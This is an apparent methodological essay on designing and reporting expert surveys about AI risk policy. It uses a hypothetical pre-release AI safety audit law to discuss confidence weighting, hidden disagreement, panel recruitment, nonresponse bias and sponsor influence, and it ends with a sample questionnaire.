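Suppose 12 experts support the audit law and 8 oppose it. The supporters all rate their confidence at 4 out of 10, and the opponents all rate theirs at 8. In a plain count, 60% support the law. Weighting each vote by the expert's confidence gives the supporters 48 points and the opponents 64, so support falls to 43%.

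That reversal depends on treating an 8 as worth exactly two 4s, though nobody on the panel said it was. If the researcher had labelled the same ten boxes from 11 to 20, the supporters would have 168 points and the opponents 144, and the law would win again with 54% of the points. Confidence may also partly reflect temperament, as with the economists' votes, in which case weighting by it would give extra influence to people who tend to be sure of their answers.

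Weighting experts by past accuracy is easier to justify than weighting them by stated confidence. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that equal weights leave a panel open to uninformed or malicious forecasters, and cites evidence that averaging only the best performers reduces error. Yet in Cooke's 49 studies, pools weighted by tested performance failed the accuracy test three times, and equally weighted pools failed it twice. Howerton and colleagues also describe equal weights as surprisingly robust. Measured skill gives so little advantage on that test that there seems to be little reason to let untested confidence decide a vote.

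It is better to publish the plain count with confidence beside it: "Twelve of 20 supported the law, but its opponents were much surer of their view." The researcher can then look at the opponents' reasons. The opponents may know something about auditors that the others don't, or they may object to regulation on principle. A legislator couldn't tell which from a percentage weighted by confidence.

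### Averages that hide a split

If 20 experts rate the audit law 1 and another 20 rate it 5, the mean is 3, the same as if all 40 had rated it 3. The median is no better, because if 21 experts rate the law 1 and 19 rate it 5, the median is 1, but it jumps to 5 if two experts switch from 1 to 5.

A mean probability can also hide disagreement. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, the mean probability that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%. The mean would be the same if every expert said 21.5%, or if three-quarters said 5% and the rest said 71%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, even though their typical severity scores were close together. A government that knew this would probably want to hear from experts at both ends of the range before choosing a policy based on the mean.

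The simplest way to show disagreement is to report how many people gave each answer. For numerical forecasts, a panel of 24 is small enough to plot each expert's forecast separately, as a line from the 10th to the 90th percentile with a dot at the median. If the lines form two clusters, the researcher should describe each cluster and the reasons its members gave.

The clusters can also guide the calculation. Howerton and colleagues point out that when predictions fall into groups with similar assumptions, as they may, they call for one method within groups and another between them. For the audit law, the researcher could average the percentiles separately among people who think developers can fool auditors and among those who think they can't, then pool the two results. Small differences within each group would cancel out, while the pooled curve would keep a peak for each theory. The size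 of each peak would depend on how many people from each side happened to be on the panel, so the report should also show the two groups' curves separately.

### Three intervals for one panel

Most survey reports put an interval around the average, and readers can easily take it for the experts' own uncertainty. Imagine that the two experts from the beginning each have 49 colleagues who agree with them completely. Half of the 100 experts expect the law to cut incidents by 10%, half expect 20%, and everyone has a standard deviation of 5 points. The researcher can truthfully report any of these:

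| What the interval describes | 95% interval, 100 experts | 95% interval, 400 experts |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all experts' best guesses | 14.0 to 16.0 | 14.5 to 15.5 |
| The law's effect, from averaged percentiles | 5.2 to 24.8 | 5.2 to 24.8 |
| The law's effect, from pooled distributions | 1.8 to 28.2 | 1.8 to 28.2 |

Only the first interval narrows as more experts answer, even though nobody has learned anything new about the law. That interval also contains neither of the best guesses the experts gave.

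Saeri and colleagues' interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is of this first kind. It doesn't mean the typical expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is between 17% and 26%. To learn how unsure the experts were of their own probabilities, the researchers would have had to ask each expert for a range. They could show how much the experts disagreed without asking anything more, by reporting the range of the middle half of the panel's answers.

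## Whom should a survey ask, and how much can it ask of them?

The average of a panel's forecasts depends on who is on the panel. Choosing people to judge the audit law is hard because no single profession knows enough about all of it. An engineer who tests AI models may know whether three months is long enough to find a dangerous capability. A lawyer can better judge whether the agency would ever collect a fine from a developer that fought it in court. A former congressional aide can better judge whether Congress would pass the bill.

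Researchers can let respondents answer only on subjects they know. Saeri and colleagues did this for their 24 AI risks, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. Everyone answered the general questions, but only people with the relevant expertise answered those on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, or chemical and biological weapons.

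The drawback is that people may specialise in a risk because it worries them, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They also had everyone pick three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity, which only people who knew about the risk had rated. The specialists may have been less worried about this risk than the others, although the severity scale may also have missed something that people care about. To find out, a researcher can ask everyone at least one question on each subject and compare the specialists with the rest.

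### Finding the experts

Lists of authors are the easiest to check because anyone can rebuild them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its Expert Survey, the researchers wrote in 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed authors of AI papers from an online repository. But these lists will contain few lawyers and hardly any congressional aides.

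Karger and colleagues drew up separate lists of economists, AI company staff and think-tank researchers, with written criteria for each. They applied the criteria again after the survey and dropped 26 of the 147 experts who had completed it, including 21 of the 90 economists.

Referrals reach officials who don't publish, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) searched for specialists online and invited them to forward the survey. Open calls reach people the researchers don't know of, but they also attract anyone who is keen to share their views.

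| Survey | Where the invited experts came from | Invited | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Separate lists for three professions | 4,866 | 147 | 3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of papers | 99,516 | 5,318 | 5% |
| Loth and colleagues | Online searches, then referrals | 454 | 54 | 12% |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Named list | 203 | 29 | 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors of papers | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
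| Saeri and colleagues | Database and referrals | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Professional networks and referrals | 350 | 111 | 32% |

These shares are only roughly comparable. The 7.6% response rate that O’Donovan and colleagues report counts everyone who started. About 5.3% finished, and the final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, which is probably why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%. Nobody knows how many people received a forwarded copy of the disinformation survey, so its true rate is probably below 12%. The other 109 members of the 272-expert panel came through an open form and professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations.

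Personal networks produced the highest response rate, probably because people are more willing to answer someone they know, but that doesn't make the panel representative. A larger sample recruited in the same way would lean in the same direction, although the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* describes the sample size as designed to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". The report's limitations section is more cautious and says that the sample may over-represent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

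### The people who don't answer

Suppose 4,866 experts are evenly split over the audit law, and 4% of its supporters answer the survey but only 2% of its opponents do. The researcher will hear from 97 supporters and 49 opponents, and report that two-thirds of experts want the law. If the rates were 16% and 14%, still two points apart, the researcher would report 53% support.

Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups. About 35% of the economists who answered Karger and colleagues' survey worked in North America, compared with 55% of those on the lists. Weighting by continent alone would count each North American about 1.6 times and each European about 0.7 times. Karger and colleagues also weighted by years of experience, because junior economists had answered more often. The weighting made the growth forecasts slightly more conservative and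 the labour-force participation forecasts more extreme, but the changes were well within the forecasts' uncertainty. The researchers considered the other groups too small to reweight.

Weights correct only for differences the researcher can see. If supporters of the law are twice as likely to answer at every age and on every continent, weighting by age and continent will leave the result at two-thirds.

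It is better to avoid attracting one side in the first place. The AI Impacts invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", didn't mention risk, and offered $50. The researchers also checked whether worried people had produced the median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was the same among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. That is good evidence against this kind of bias, though it comes from the survey's own defenders. An invitation to judge the audit law could likewise mention "AI policy" without mentioning audits.

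### Two panels, two pictures of the danger

In the national security survey, 87% of respondents put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk. These results don't show that generals and diplomats fear AI far more than the people who study it, because the first group estimated a probability and the second named their greatest worry.

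Much of the gap comes from differences between the questions. A researcher who writes "unemployment" as their one worry may still see a 10% chance of losing control of AI. AI Impacts asked a similar population for probabilities and got the 5% median, while most of the security practitioners put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. These two questions are more alike, and on them the practitioners look less worried than the researchers, although the researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no 50-year limit. Both groups agreed about misuse. Among the practitioners, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to US national security, and malicious use was the researchers' most common worry, at 11%.

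O'Donovan and colleagues also collected their answers almost two years before the security survey began, in June and July 2024, though they did not publish until March 2026.

Comparing groups within one survey gives better evidence of how the choice of panel affects results, because everyone answers the same question at the same time. Among the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think so. That share could therefore differ fivefold depending on which of the two groups a survey recruited. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% vs. 4%), and people in companies were more likely than others to name hype (7% vs. 4%).

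Panel members' professions probably also affect how they read a vague phrase such as "severe harm". A defence official may think of a biological weapon, while a university researcher may think of a biased medical system.

### Employers, sponsors and names

The audit law would cost AI companies money, so their employees have a stake in the result. They are also hard to recruit. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to company staff, and 30 people finished, or roughly one in 74. The rate for think-tank researchers was one in 22.

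Employees don't always take their industry's side. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work, close to the 47% of academics who said so. But the industry researchers were more likely than the academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

The survey should include industry experts because they know things about audits that outsiders don't, but their answers don't need extra weight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that industry already has an enormous advantage in influencing AI rules through the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. Other experts have interests too. Auditors would gain customers from the law, and academics like to see their research used. Over half of the commenters in that study of submissions to US regulators cited their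 own work. The simplest remedy is to ask everyone whether their employer would gain or lose, and to publish the results for each group.

Sponsors have views too. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the national security survey and was a partner in it, also hosts a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters don't determine its conclusions. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the 272-expert study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

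AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for such surveys is easy to find. This is a fair answer to the charge that it skews results. But a funder who worries about catastrophes will pay for questions about them, and the headlines will then be about catastrophes even if everyone involved is honest. A researcher can reduce this problem by having an opponent of the audit law review the questions and by publishing the whole questionnaire.

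Respondents may be franker if nobody can identify them. Half of the 54 experts surveyed by Loth and colleagues chose full anonymity, and 13 allowed the researchers to quote them by name. Anonymity is harder in a survey with several rounds, because the researchers have to match each person's answers from one round to the next. Ojanen and colleagues could see who had answered, although the respondents could not. Researchers could match answers without names if each respondent invented a code and used a separate form for their name and payment details. In the security survey, 16 people answered in an interview, where an official might hesitate to call their own agency incompetent.

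### Fifteen minutes or eight hours?

| Survey | Effort per person | What the time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | About 10 to 12 minutes | A few forecasts with confidence ratings, and a list of events that might change them |
| AI Impacts | About 15 minutes | Several wordings of the same question, each for a random part of the sample |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 30 to 50 minutes | More than 70 questions, including percentile forecasts and specialist sections |
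| Saeri and colleagues | Three rounds over three months | Written reasons, and revisions after reading other people's |
| Karger and colleagues | Eight hours on average | Historical data, detailed forecasts with reasons, and a chance to correct contradictions |

Giving each respondent a random subset of the questions lets a survey ask more while staying short. Most questions in the Expert Survey went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so the researchers could ask far more questions than any one person had time to answer. But they can't compare a person's answers to two questions if that person saw only one of them.

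Long surveys get more thought from fewer people. At a quarter of an hour each, 2,778 AI researchers gave about 700 hours in total, while 147 experts at eight hours each gave nearly 1,200. But busy people drop out. Karger and colleagues wanted 50 well-known economists and invited every Nobel laureate in the field, among others. They paid experts $100 an hour, and their final sample included two. Three rounds seem easier to bear, since 79% of the 272 experts completed all of them. The form already contained their earlier answers, so they didn't have to start again each time.

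A 15-minute survey is a reasonable compromise for the audit law. Officials and senior engineers may agree to take it, and it is long enough to cover one carefully described policy.

### A questionnaire on the audit law

The panel would have about 100 people, with roughly equal numbers from AI development and testing, technology law, and legislatures or regulators. After a question about their field, they would read this:

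> Congress would require companies that develop AI models to pass an independent safety audit before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A federal agency would accredit the auditors and could fine violators up to 3% of annual revenue. Developers would pay for the audits, and auditors would have three months to complete each one. The law would take effect on 1 January 2028. Without this law, no federal law would require such audits. A "severe incident" is an event that kills at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion, and that would not have happened without an AI model released after 1 January 2028.

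| | Question | Answer options | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of these do you know best from your own work? | Building or testing AI models; technology law; legislatures or regulators; none of these | 0.5 |
| 2 | Please read the description of the law. | Continue | 1 |
| 3 | Imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. Of every 100 severe incidents that would happen by the end of 2032 without the law, how many would still happen with it? Give the most likely number, a realistic minimum and a realistic maximum. How likely is a number below your minimum? How likely is one above your maximum? | Three numbers, which may exceed 100, and two percentages; don't know | 4 |
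| 4 | One specialist question (below) | 0–100%; don't know | 1 |
| 5 | If Congress passed the law, how practicable would it be to enforce from 2028? What would be the main obstacle? | Not at all, slightly, fairly, very or extremely practicable; don't know. Too few auditors; unreliable tests; lawsuits; a weak agency; other (please specify); no serious obstacle | 1.5 |
| 6 | If the law prevented 20 of every 100 severe incidents, how good or bad would it be overall? | Very bad; fairly bad; neither; fairly good; very good; don't know | 0.5 |
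| 7 | Should Congress pass this law? | Yes, as written; only if certain clauses change (tick which); no; don't know | 1.5 |
| 8 | What finding would reverse your answer to question 7? How likely is it that a good one-year study would produce that finding? | Text, or "nothing would"; 0–100% | 2 |
| 9 | Without the law, how likely is at least one severe incident by the end of 2032? If you studied this for a week, between which two figures would you expect your answer to end up? | Three percentages, decimals allowed; don't know | 1.5 |
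| 10 | What other policy would do more to prevent severe incidents? | Text (optional) | 1 |
| 11 | Who is your main employer? Would it gain or lose money if the law passed? | AI company; other company; university; government; non-profit; other. Gain; lose; neither; don't know. Prefer not to say (both questions) | 0.5 |

Question 4 depends on the answer to question 1, and people who chose "none of these" skip it:

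- **Building or testing AI models:** "If a model could cause a severe incident, how likely is it that a three-month audit would reveal this?"
- **Technology law:** "If a large developer broke the law, how likely is it that the agency would collect a fine within three years?"
- **Legislatures or regulators:** "How likely is it that Congress will pass this law by the end of 2027?"

Anyone who answers "don't know" to question 3 or 7 also picks a reason. The obstacles in question 5 appear in random order, except for the last two. The risk question comes after respondents have judged the law, so that thinking about disasters doesn't push them towards supporting it.

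The wording test is in question 3. A random half of the panel sees "how many would the law prevent?" instead of "how many would still happen with it?", and can enter negative numbers. The two versions are logically equivalent, because if 85 of 100 incidents still happen, the law prevented 15. If best guesses have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 50 is about 6 incidents per 100. Testing two wordings of the yes-or-no verdict would be much less informative, with a margin of about 20 percentage points.

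The times are estimates, so a few people from each profession should try the questionnaire first. If they need more than 15 minutes, question 10 is the first to cut.
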